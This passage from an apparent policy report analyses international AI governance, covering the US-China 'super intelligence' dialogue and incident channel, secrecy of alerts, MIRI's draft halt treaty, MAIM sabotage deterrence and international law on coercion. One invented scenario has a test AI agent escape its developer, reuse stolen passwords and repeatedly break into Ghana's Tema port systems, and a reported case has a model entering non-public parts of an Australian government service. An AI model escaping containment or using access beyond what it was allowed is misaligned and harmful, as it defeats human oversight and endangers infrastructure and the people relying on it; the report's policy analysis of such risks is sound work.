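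AI companies also have influence over governments. Changing AI suppliers is expensive, so a government has to consider that a company might leave if it dislikes the rules, even if the company never threatens to. Officials may also depend on the same company to explain what its technology can do.

Earlier treaties can also make it harder for a country to take part. The World Bank warns that digital trade agreements increasingly stop governments from demanding source code or algorithms. A country bound by such an agreement might be unable to give inspectors what an AI treaty required, unless the agreement had an exception for law enforcement or the other parties agreed to change it.

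Small states can rarely avoid depending on other countries by building everything at home. A national data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and the World Bank thinks that pursuing complete independence could become a development trap, because small countries pay the most to duplicate what larger ones already have. It recommends using several suppliers and openly available models, which would make a sudden loss of access less damaging but would not give a small state control over frontier development.

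### Access or safety

Many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it. At the New Delhi summit, Kenya's technology minister, William Kabogo, asked for affordable computing power, trustworthy cloud services, representative data, skills and research, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that Latin America supplies much of the lithium and copper that AI needs but risks exclusion from its governance and profits. Cuba and Russia objected to unilateral restrictions on technology. Governments already under sanctions may see a treaty that relies on withholding chips as another sanction.

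Public opinion differs in a similar way. The World Bank cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 57 percent of people in emerging economies said they trusted AI and 84 percent said they accepted it, compared with 39 and 65 percent in advanced economies. Greater enthusiasm does not mean opposition to rules, however, since majorities in every country surveyed except India thought AI needed regulation.

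These priorities are reasonable. Poorer countries have the most severe shortages of radiologists, for example, and AI that reads scans could help their patients now. Extreme risk is uncertain, and the companies creating it are in other countries. A health minister with a limited budget may well think that the countries building superintelligence should pay to control it.

However, whether a country wants safety or access does not depend simply on whether it is rich or poor. Kenya signed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua. She also reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's communications ministry took from the meeting that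 countries should share AI's benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

How far the two aims conflict depends on what a government means by access. A halt on frontier training would still let Barbados use and test existing models. The conflict begins if access also means being able to "build", Mottley's word. The Bridgetown participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Under MIRI's draft, all but the smallest pools would need monitoring, and none could host large training runs. Supporters of a halt could answer that supervised computing power would be one of the rewards for joining. That offer would persuade governments only if the computing power arrived at the same time as the restrictions, or at least on a fixed date.

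Hardware is not enough either. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian minister for innovation, warned in September that access to technology means little to a country that can't use and maintain it, as The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports. He wanted small island states involved from the outset.

### Whether a small group should act first

Including everyone from the start takes time. The UN Dialogue first met 22 months after members agreed to create it. If the computation needed for a given model falls threefold each year, it would have dropped to less than a seventh in that time. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* concludes that binding global rules are unrealistic while governments mistrust one another and have different information and priorities. It recommends starting with national measures, bilateral agreements, and groups of laboratories, using compatible procedures so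 that these arrangements can be combined later.

Wide membership can also dilute an agreement. Just before Guterres proposed his framework in Bridgetown, Gill explained that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Almost any government could accept that, including one that did not intend to limit what its companies build.

Small groups are not always fast or decisive. The relatively small Seoul group promised shared risk thresholds, but the Paris Call still lacked them. Agreements that begin with a few countries also do not always spread, as two environmental treaties show.

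In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, as Anomaly recounts, limited greenhouse gas emissions in only 38 wealthy countries and set no limits for more than 150 others. Most of those countries joined it, but its limits never spread to the large developing economies.

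Barrett's explanation is that Montreal restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, whereas Kyoto did not. *Earth stewardship* describes how this kind of threat turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. In the earlier example, suppose each member imposes a penalty worth 0.2 on every outsider, without losing anything itself. The penalty has little effect when the treaty has four members. With twelve members, an outsider still stays out, because it gets 9.6 outside and would get 9.5 by joining. With thirteen, it gets 10.4 outside and 10.5 inside, so it joins, and so does every other outsider.

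Anomaly thinks trade rules are only part of the explanation. CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive, especially for poor countries. Barrett adds that poorer countries needed payments to give up CFCs. We therefore shouldn't expect copying Montreal's sanctions to produce the same result.

An AI treaty could penalize countries that stay out by denying them advanced chips, which would be almost impossible to get elsewhere if the United States, China and the main chip-making countries had all joined. It is less clear that members would have a cheap substitute for the AI they gave up, because existing models would make up for only part of the benefits lost in a halt. The treaty would also need to include payments to poorer members, with the amount set before they joined.

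The claim that a small group must act first is therefore only partly right. It is convincing for practical measures such as incident channels and common tests, which a few governments can start immediately and others can adopt later. But a small group can limit training effectively only if it includes the states that could break the limits, so twenty middle powers acting quickly would not be enough.

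Starting small also puts states that join later at a lasting disadvantage. The World Bank reports that Japan, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and other countries outside Europe have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. A government that joins now can choose how to apply the treaty at home, but it must accept a text that others have finished. Founders could reduce this disadvantage by setting a date for renegotiation and publishing the terms of entry at the start. They would have less reason to do so once the penalties for staying outside were effective.

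## What have the United States and China agreed between themselves, and what can others see?

The United States and China, which together control most of the world's frontier AI, agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue about AI and to set up an incident channel. Other governments know about this from a few sentences in each side's summary of a summit and from later statements by American officials.

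### From New York to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had met about AI risks once before the current talks, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The current talks began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI part of the meeting in one sentence. Four days later China's commerce ministry called that part the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using the trade talks made it easy to arrange a meeting, but it also put AI on the same agenda as tariffs, where negotiators can trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

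Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that at these talks the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published accounts of what he and President Trump had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the Chinese one.

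| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Keeps "AI" throughout |

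Apart from the name, the two versions are almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the text together. The White House announced an agreement on the name, but Beijing didn't use that name in its own version. The difference matters because the channel has no public definition of an incident. In the strict sense of "SI incident", there is nothing yet to report, but in the White House's looser sense, the term could cover anything from a faulty chatbot to an attack on a power grid.

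The two countries' militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). China listed the memorandum separately from the AI channel, and neither government has explained which line an official should use if a military AI system fails.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither subject.

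Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the main result as a decision to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

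### Whether the November round took place

There is no public evidence that officials held the promised November session. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the session. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the next exchange would be the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. The leaders did discuss AI, so both governments could claim to have met the deadline.

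A conversation between two presidents is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the conversation lasted about an hour. The presidents also discussed trade, farm exports, Taiwan and drug smuggling, which left little time to compare methods for testing models. Neither leader announced that the incident channel was working.

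Trump told the US network NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Because nobody has defined the guardrails, this is closer to an expression of interest than to an agreement.

Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November, after he returned home. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. He also said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

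If a general ordered an attack and AI-controlled drones then chose each target themselves, the attack would comply with the narrower version, because a human launched it, but violate the broader one. Neither version specifies how much a human must understand before approving a recommendation.

China's published account doesn't confirm either version. Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견..."건설적 전략 안정 관계 구축하자"* (2026), a report in Korean, says Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no understanding about military decisions. Xi's general statement is compatible with what Bessent described, and Beijing may have left the rest out. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. A government that wants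 to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding can quote only an American official's recollection.

### What each side wants

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, as he agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, supports talking to China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

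Bessent wants the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between two systems whose interests will not always coincide. He also thinks American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are using. These aims are compatible as long as the talks cover only warnings and testing methods, but they would conflict if China asked for limits on the capabilities of American models.

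Xi wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, and at a conference in Shanghai in July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. During the Washington visit, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

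Smaller states will find the Chinese position more welcoming, since it at least gives them a forum. But China has published no more about the incident channel than the United States has, and it gives up little by supporting the UN in general while the United States blocks binding rules there.

### What is not public

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Bessent's speech in November clarified only that a government would report serious incidents involving its own models. Several practical matters remain unknown outside the two governments, and perhaps inside them:

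- **The trigger.** Washington proposed a threshold of threats to national security, but neither official text includes it. An incident that shut down hospitals in Kenya might not threaten the security of either superpower.
- **The staff.** Neither government has named the office that would send and receive alerts. A finance ministry, a military command and a cybersecurity agency would each notice different things, and an alert at three in the morning is useful only if someone reads it.
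- **The response.** The receiving government might have to acknowledge the alert, share what it knows or do nothing. Neither has promised to shut down a model.
- **Other countries.** Neither text mentions telling them.

EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares the plan to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

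The Cold War agreements were more explicit. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The two countries published the text, so other governments could read which incidents required a warning, even though they would never see the warnings.

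### An alert that stops at two capitals

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent on a Saturday night, and the agent escapes into the network of a firm that sells software for running container ports. The firm's customers include several Chinese ports and Tema, the largest port in Ghana.

The company notices at once and tells the US government three hours later. Officials see that Chinese ports use the software, and they worry that Beijing will mistake a failure there for an American cyberattack. Five hours after the escape, they send an alert through the channel. The Chinese ports disconnect from the supplier, and nobody in Beijing suspects an attack, as the channel's designers intended.

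Nine hours after the escape, the agent uses the supplier's passwords to enter the system at Tema, and the cranes stop receiving instructions. The port's engineers assume criminals are responsible. They restore the system from a backup and reconnect it to the supplier, which lets the agent back in. On Monday evening the company publishes a statement, and Ghana's government learns that the United States and China had both known about the danger four hours before its port failed.

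Nobody in this story broke a promise. The Americans were trying to avoid a military crisis and did not check the rest of the customer list. The Chinese had received the information in confidence and may not have known that Tema used the same software. The Paris Call's promise to share warnings did not apply because neither superpower had signed it.

The warning Ghana needed was also much shorter than the one Beijing needed. To believe that the incident was an accident, Chinese officials might want to know which company was responsible, what the agent was doing and how it got out. Ghana only needed to be told to disconnect from the supplier until further notice, and that message would have revealed almost nothing about the model.

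A milder version of this has already happened. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident crossed a border but did not involve China, so an American alert to Beijing would not have helped Australia.

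### Why rivals may need secrecy

An official who reports a loss of control is admitting that a company or a government agency made a serious mistake. If every alert became public, officials would have a reason to wait until they were certain, and by then the warning might be too late. The company responsible would also press them to wait, since it could lose customers and much of its market value if the news got out.

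Alerts may also contain dangerous details. An explanation of how a model got through a company's defences reveals what the model can do and which defences fail. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, but warns that distrust might still hinder it. If the two governments can barely share such information with each other, they will not want to send all of it to 190 other governments.

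Domestic politics adds to this. Trump has told voters that he opposes international control of AI, and Xi would not want to appear to accept American limits on Chinese technology. An American official who seemed too open with China would be taking a personal risk. Both leaders can make small concessions more easily if they don't have to announce them.

Secrecy has helped to prevent disaster before. In 1962, the United States helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by privately promising the Soviet Union that it would withdraw American nuclear missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy could not have made this promise publicly without appearing to give in. But the missiles were part of Turkey's defences, and neither superpower told the Turkish government that their withdrawal was part of a deal.

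A similar bargain over AI would be hard for outsiders to detect. Washington might let China buy better chips in return for a promise about testing. An American ally would see that the chip rules had changed, but could not tell whether the change was a commercial decision, a safety measure or a concession on something unrelated. The two governments might also privately agree to put joint pressure on other states.

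Promises that only two governments know about are also weak because only the other government can object if one breaks them. If China broke the understanding on military decisions, the United States might keep quiet to protect a trade truce. When a promise is published, other governments, journalists and researchers can compare what they see with what was promised.

Excluded states also have to plan without the information. A government deciding whether to connect its hospitals to an American model would like to know how often such models have caused serious incidents. If the incidents appear only in alerts between Washington and Beijing, that government will underestimate the risk.

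### What nuclear diplomacy kept secret

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on stricter conditions of sale. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They kept the meetings secret, partly because France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, did not want to be seen joining a bloc of suppliers. The press soon learned of the meetings, but not what the members were agreeing.

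The suppliers adopted common guidelines in early 1976, but the IAEA did not publish them until 1978, so for about two years importing countries were subject to rules they could not read. After publication, many developing countries objected that a cartel was restricting the peaceful technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members.

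This history supports the case for starting in private. Two rival superpowers agreed on export rules during the Cold War, which they might not have managed with buyers watching. The history also illustrates how little publishing the rules later helps those left out, since importers learned the conditions only after they had lost the chance to argue about them.

The IAEA separates secret from public information more carefully in its inspections. Its agreements with states require it to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information that inspectors obtain. It does not publish inspectors' measurements from a particular plant, but every year it publishes its conclusions about whether states' nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. Its board must report any violation to all members and to the Security Council.

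Other governments can accept a conclusion without seeing the data when inspectors who work for neither side have examined it. The American-Chinese track has no such inspectors, and the two governments that are supposed to restrain each other keep both the evidence and the conclusions. Even the two-member council in MIRI's draft would have a technical staff to examine the evidence.

### Informing others without revealing secrets

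Publishing the terms of the channel would be the easiest improvement. Washington and Moscow published the 1963 agreement that created their hotline, including the route of the cable, but kept the messages secret. An equivalent text for AI could define a serious incident, name the responsible offices and set out what the receiver must do. The main drawback is that either side could then argue that an embarrassing case fell just short of the definition. Publication would not reveal a separate private deal, but outsiders could at least notice if a later policy contradicted the text.

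The two governments could also issue a joint report each year. It might give the number of alerts, how long each took to send, and how many involved systems in other countries, without naming a company or model. Serious incidents may be rare, however, and if the report listed only one alert, analysts could probably work out which company it concerned. The governments might therefore have to combine several years or delay the details. The larger weakness is that they would be reporting on themselves, though a neutral observer could check their reports.

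An official from Singapore or Switzerland, for example, could see the log of alerts and confirm that the annual report matched it, without receiving the technical attachments. This remedy would come closest to the IAEA's arrangement, but it is also the one Washington is most likely to refuse. Kratsios's objection to dialogue that drifts toward global governance would apply to almost any outsider with a right to inspect the log. Both governments would also worry that the observer's computers might be easier to hack than their own.

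The most useful remedy for a country like Ghana is a duty to warn affected states. Governments accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By September, governments had negotiated a convention on notification. If a nuclear accident on a state's territory may physically affect another country, the state must promptly notify that country, directly or through the IAEA. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, and the convention has no penalties.

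Under an AI version, a government that sends an alert through the channel could also be required to warn every other country whose systems are at risk. The warning would contain only what the recipient needed to protect itself. Identifying those countries would be harder than it is for fallout, which follows the wind, but software suppliers usually know who their customers are. In the invented case, someone would have had four hours to check one firm's customer list and contact Ghana's national cybersecurity team.

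There are good reasons to limit such warnings. Telling many governments that a supplier is vulnerable may also alert criminals, and officials who receive too many false alarms will start to ignore them. A rule that covered only states with exposed systems would reduce both problems. But it would leave some countries unwarned when nobody knew where a model had gone, which may be common in the first hours.

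A duty to warn would do nothing about hidden bargains. But the United States is more likely to accept it than to accept an observer, because it creates no regulator and limits no model, and either superpower could adopt it alone. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where other leaders could ask them in person to adopt it.

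## When does cooperation become coercion of other states?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would have to decide what to do about a country that refused. They could leave it alone, pay it, stop trading with it or bomb its data centres.

One state coerces another when it threatens to harm the other state, or to take away something that state has a right to, unless it gives up a choice that is its own to make. A state that sets an ordinary condition on trade offers something new and asks for something in return. If the Netherlands will sell a new chip-making machine only to a country that admits inspectors, the country can refuse and be no worse off than before. If Dutch engineers stop servicing machines the country has already paid for until it signs a treaty, the country loses something it had.

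Cooperation is harder to distinguish from coercion when every supplier sets the same condition. A country that can't buy AI chips from one seller can normally try another, but not if every major supplier has joined the same treaty. International law defines unlawful economic pressure narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by arming rebels, but that cutting off aid and trade did not break the general rule against intervention.

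Coercion isn't always wrong. A government coerces a factory owner when it fines them for poisoning a river, and few people object. Whether coercion is wrong depends on how good the enforcer's grounds are and how it uses its power.

| Tool | What it does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Stops a country from expanding its computing power | Western export controls on the Communist bloc |
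| Sanctions | Damages the wider economy | UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test |
| Cyber sabotage | Corrupts or destroys equipment | Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 |
| Military force | Destroys sites and may kill people | Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 |

The order of severity is only rough. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that can't replace them will eventually struggle to run AI in its hospitals. A cyberattack that spoils one training run might hurt far fewer people than years of sanctions.

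### What MIRI's draft allows

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team would have a council of the United States and China oversee a halt to large training runs. It provides for every tool in the table. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-party states and would need the treaty organisation's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the kind of processors in phones and laptops. The draft also proposes banning imports of AI services from these states, restricting their supplies of raw materials, and arresting researchers who move there to do forbidden work.

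If this failed, the draft would permit "protective actions". Any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres, even if that country had never signed the treaty.

A member accused of breaking the rules would usually get more warning. It would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, demand the member's hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. A state that left the treaty could still be a target.

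The draft includes several safeguards:

- Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and members must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- Nobody may use an action to annex territory, change a government or extract resources.
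- The attacking state must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, as soon as security permits.
- The council reviews every action and can penalise misuse.

Scher and colleagues state members' right to attack explicitly, where other treaties leave it unsaid, because they think a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse harder. That argument is reasonable, but the council's review of attacks is weak. The United States could block any finding that it had acted wrongly. Only members can file complaints, and a member may attack before the council has considered the evidence. On paper, Barbados and the United States would have the same right to disable data centres in each other's territory.

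Under the draft, members would also presume that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, which makes it easy to accuse a country of something it isn't doing. Suppose Kenya stays outside the treaty and its university goes ahead with the Swahili model from the earlier example. Members would presume that the university was trying to build superintelligence. The proportionality requirement ought to prevent an attack, but Kenya would have nobody to appeal to if a member disagreed.

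### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that a government would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use the system to dominate other states or might lose control of it. The government would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded, starting with covert interference in training runs and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. If every leading state expected this, none would dare to attempt such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

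Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the condition for a surprise nuclear attack to be worthwhile:

πV > (1 − π)D + I

Here π is the chance that the attack disarms the enemy, V is the value of winning, D is the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and I is the cost of trying. If π is 10 percent, D is 100 and I is 1, V must exceed 910. If D doubles, V must exceed 1,810, so a state has more reason to wait when a nuclear war would be worse.

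In the paper's model of a race to AGI, this restraint disappears. The loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates it in every field. A country that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause a catastrophe anyway. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival before it wins, since they couldn't retaliate afterward.

Critics doubt that this would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible unless a state is prepared to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, although they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

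Knowing when to act is also a problem. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals can't reliably observe each other's progress. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not meet the established conditions for stable deterrence.

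Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. They do propose one line, which a country would cross by letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would give a rival time to intervene. They also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM.

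This last reply is only partly convincing. Those dangers already exist, but a policy of sabotage gives governments more occasions to act on bad information. The policy also works best if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

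Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, has put rough numbers on the argument, using China and the United States as the example:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |
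| All three | about 25% |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the steps are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. But even someone who found each step more likely than not could reasonably expect that not all of them will happen.

Whether restraint under threat of sabotage counts as cooperation depends on who can make the threat. The RAND critics call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They also expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, because rivals who fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. That is plausible between the United States and China, because each could damage the other's programme and so has something to trade. The arms control treaties of the Cold War grew out of a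 similar standoff.

Most states can't sabotage another country's AI project. If a smaller state gave up its own project because it feared an attack, it would be yielding to a threat and would get no promise of restraint in return. It might still benefit if the superpowers slowed down. The argument that sabotage is self-defence assumes that the target is seeking dominance, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the saboteur alone judges whether it is.

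### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. If Kenya did not join MIRI's draft treaty, members could agree not to sell it chips, unless they had promised otherwise in a trade agreement, but they could not make its training runs illegal. They could also agree, as the draft says, that a proper protective action is not an act of aggression, but Kenya could still call it one.

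Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. When the convention was negotiated, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference instead issued a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A country that joined an AI treaty to avoid an airstrike would therefore not be legally bound by it, but one that joined to avoid sanctions probably would be.

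The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. One exception is self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on this article, arguing that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act early. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. But training a model is not an armed attack, and nobody could say whether or when the harm would come.

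In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favour, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council did not condemn the 2025 strikes on Iran, but the United States took part in them and has a veto, so the Council's silence is weak evidence about the law.

The other exception is force that the Security Council authorises. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can also require every UN member, including states outside a treaty, to apply sanctions or meet other obligations. It needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. Smaller states have some influence because the five, even if they all agree, still need votes from four of the ten elected members. The Council could lawfully act against Kenya, but in practice it could not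 act against the United States or China, the two states most able to build superintelligence, because each has a veto.

### Two unequal precedents

The UN Security Council has previously used its power to bind all states to rules on dangerous technology. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every government to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must make it a crime for these groups to seek such weapons, secure dangerous materials and control exports. The permanent members negotiated the text for months before showing it to the rest of the Council. India and other countries objected that the Council's fifteen members were making law for everyone else.

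More than 180 states have since reported to the committee that oversees the resolution, and many have passed new laws. Poorer countries have often fallen behind because they lack staff and money. The committee mostly offers them help and does not punish them. It is hard to know how many attacks the resolution has prevented, if any.

A Security Council resolution similar to Resolution 1540 could quickly require every government to stop private groups from secretly training dangerous AI. It would be much less useful against governments. Resolution 1540 does not restrict the permanent members' own weapons, which is partly why they could agree on it.

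The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obtained consent through an openly unequal bargain. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being. The other members promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

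The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty-five within about a decade. Today there are nine, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

The five have kept their side of the bargain less well. The United States and Russia dismantled most of their Cold War stockpiles, but all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. When the treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, the other members agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for further promises, giving up their best opportunity to make renewal depend on disarmament.

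### A shared danger or a permanent lead

The main argument for forcing states to comply is that a single careless project, even one outside the treaty, could kill everyone. If that is right, a country that insists on its sovereign right to build superintelligence is also making a choice for billions of people who never agreed to it. The principle of consent protects a state's control over its own affairs, but a serious risk of human extinction concerns every state. Supporters can also argue that letting any government opt out would allow the most reckless one to undermine everyone's safety.

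The case against a halt is that the United States and China could use safety to justify making their lead permanent. A halt would leave existing models in place, and the strongest of those are American and Chinese. Under MIRI's draft, members would need the owners' consent to access models they had not trained. The council could also cap the world's production of AI chips and decide which countries could buy the machines that make them. Other states would be unable to catch up until the United States and China chose to end the halt.

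Supporters of MAIM give grounds for this suspicion in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they describe it as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that the United States might use a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and warns that fear of this could tempt adversaries into preventive conflict. Smaller states have even less protection against such treatment.

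People on both sides can agree that superintelligence would be dangerous but disagree about whether anyone could control it. If nobody could, the United States and China would gain nothing by building it, and stopping others from building it would protect everyone, including themselves. But if control is possible, the leading states could gain a great deal by keeping superintelligence from others, and might later build it themselves.

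This is most of the disagreement, but a lead in ordinary AI is valuable even if superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government might sincerely fear extinction and still be glad to keep its competitors behind.

### Telling enforcement from domination

Outsiders can't see a government's motives, but they can test them by looking at which terms it accepts. A government that only wanted to prevent a disaster would lose fairly little by obeying the limits it enforces, letting others challenge its evidence, using the mildest measure that works, compensating for its mistakes, and giving up its powers when the danger has passed. Most of these terms would hinder a government that wanted to protect its lead.

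| Test | How MIRI's draft does |
|---|---|
| Equal rules for the enforcers | The same training limits for everyone, but the United States and China can each block inspections and penalties |
| Evidence open to challenge | Accused members have five days to respond; non-party states have no right to a hearing |
| Proportion | Required, but the presumption about unauthorised training weakens it |
| Compensation | None for a country that a member attacks by mistake |
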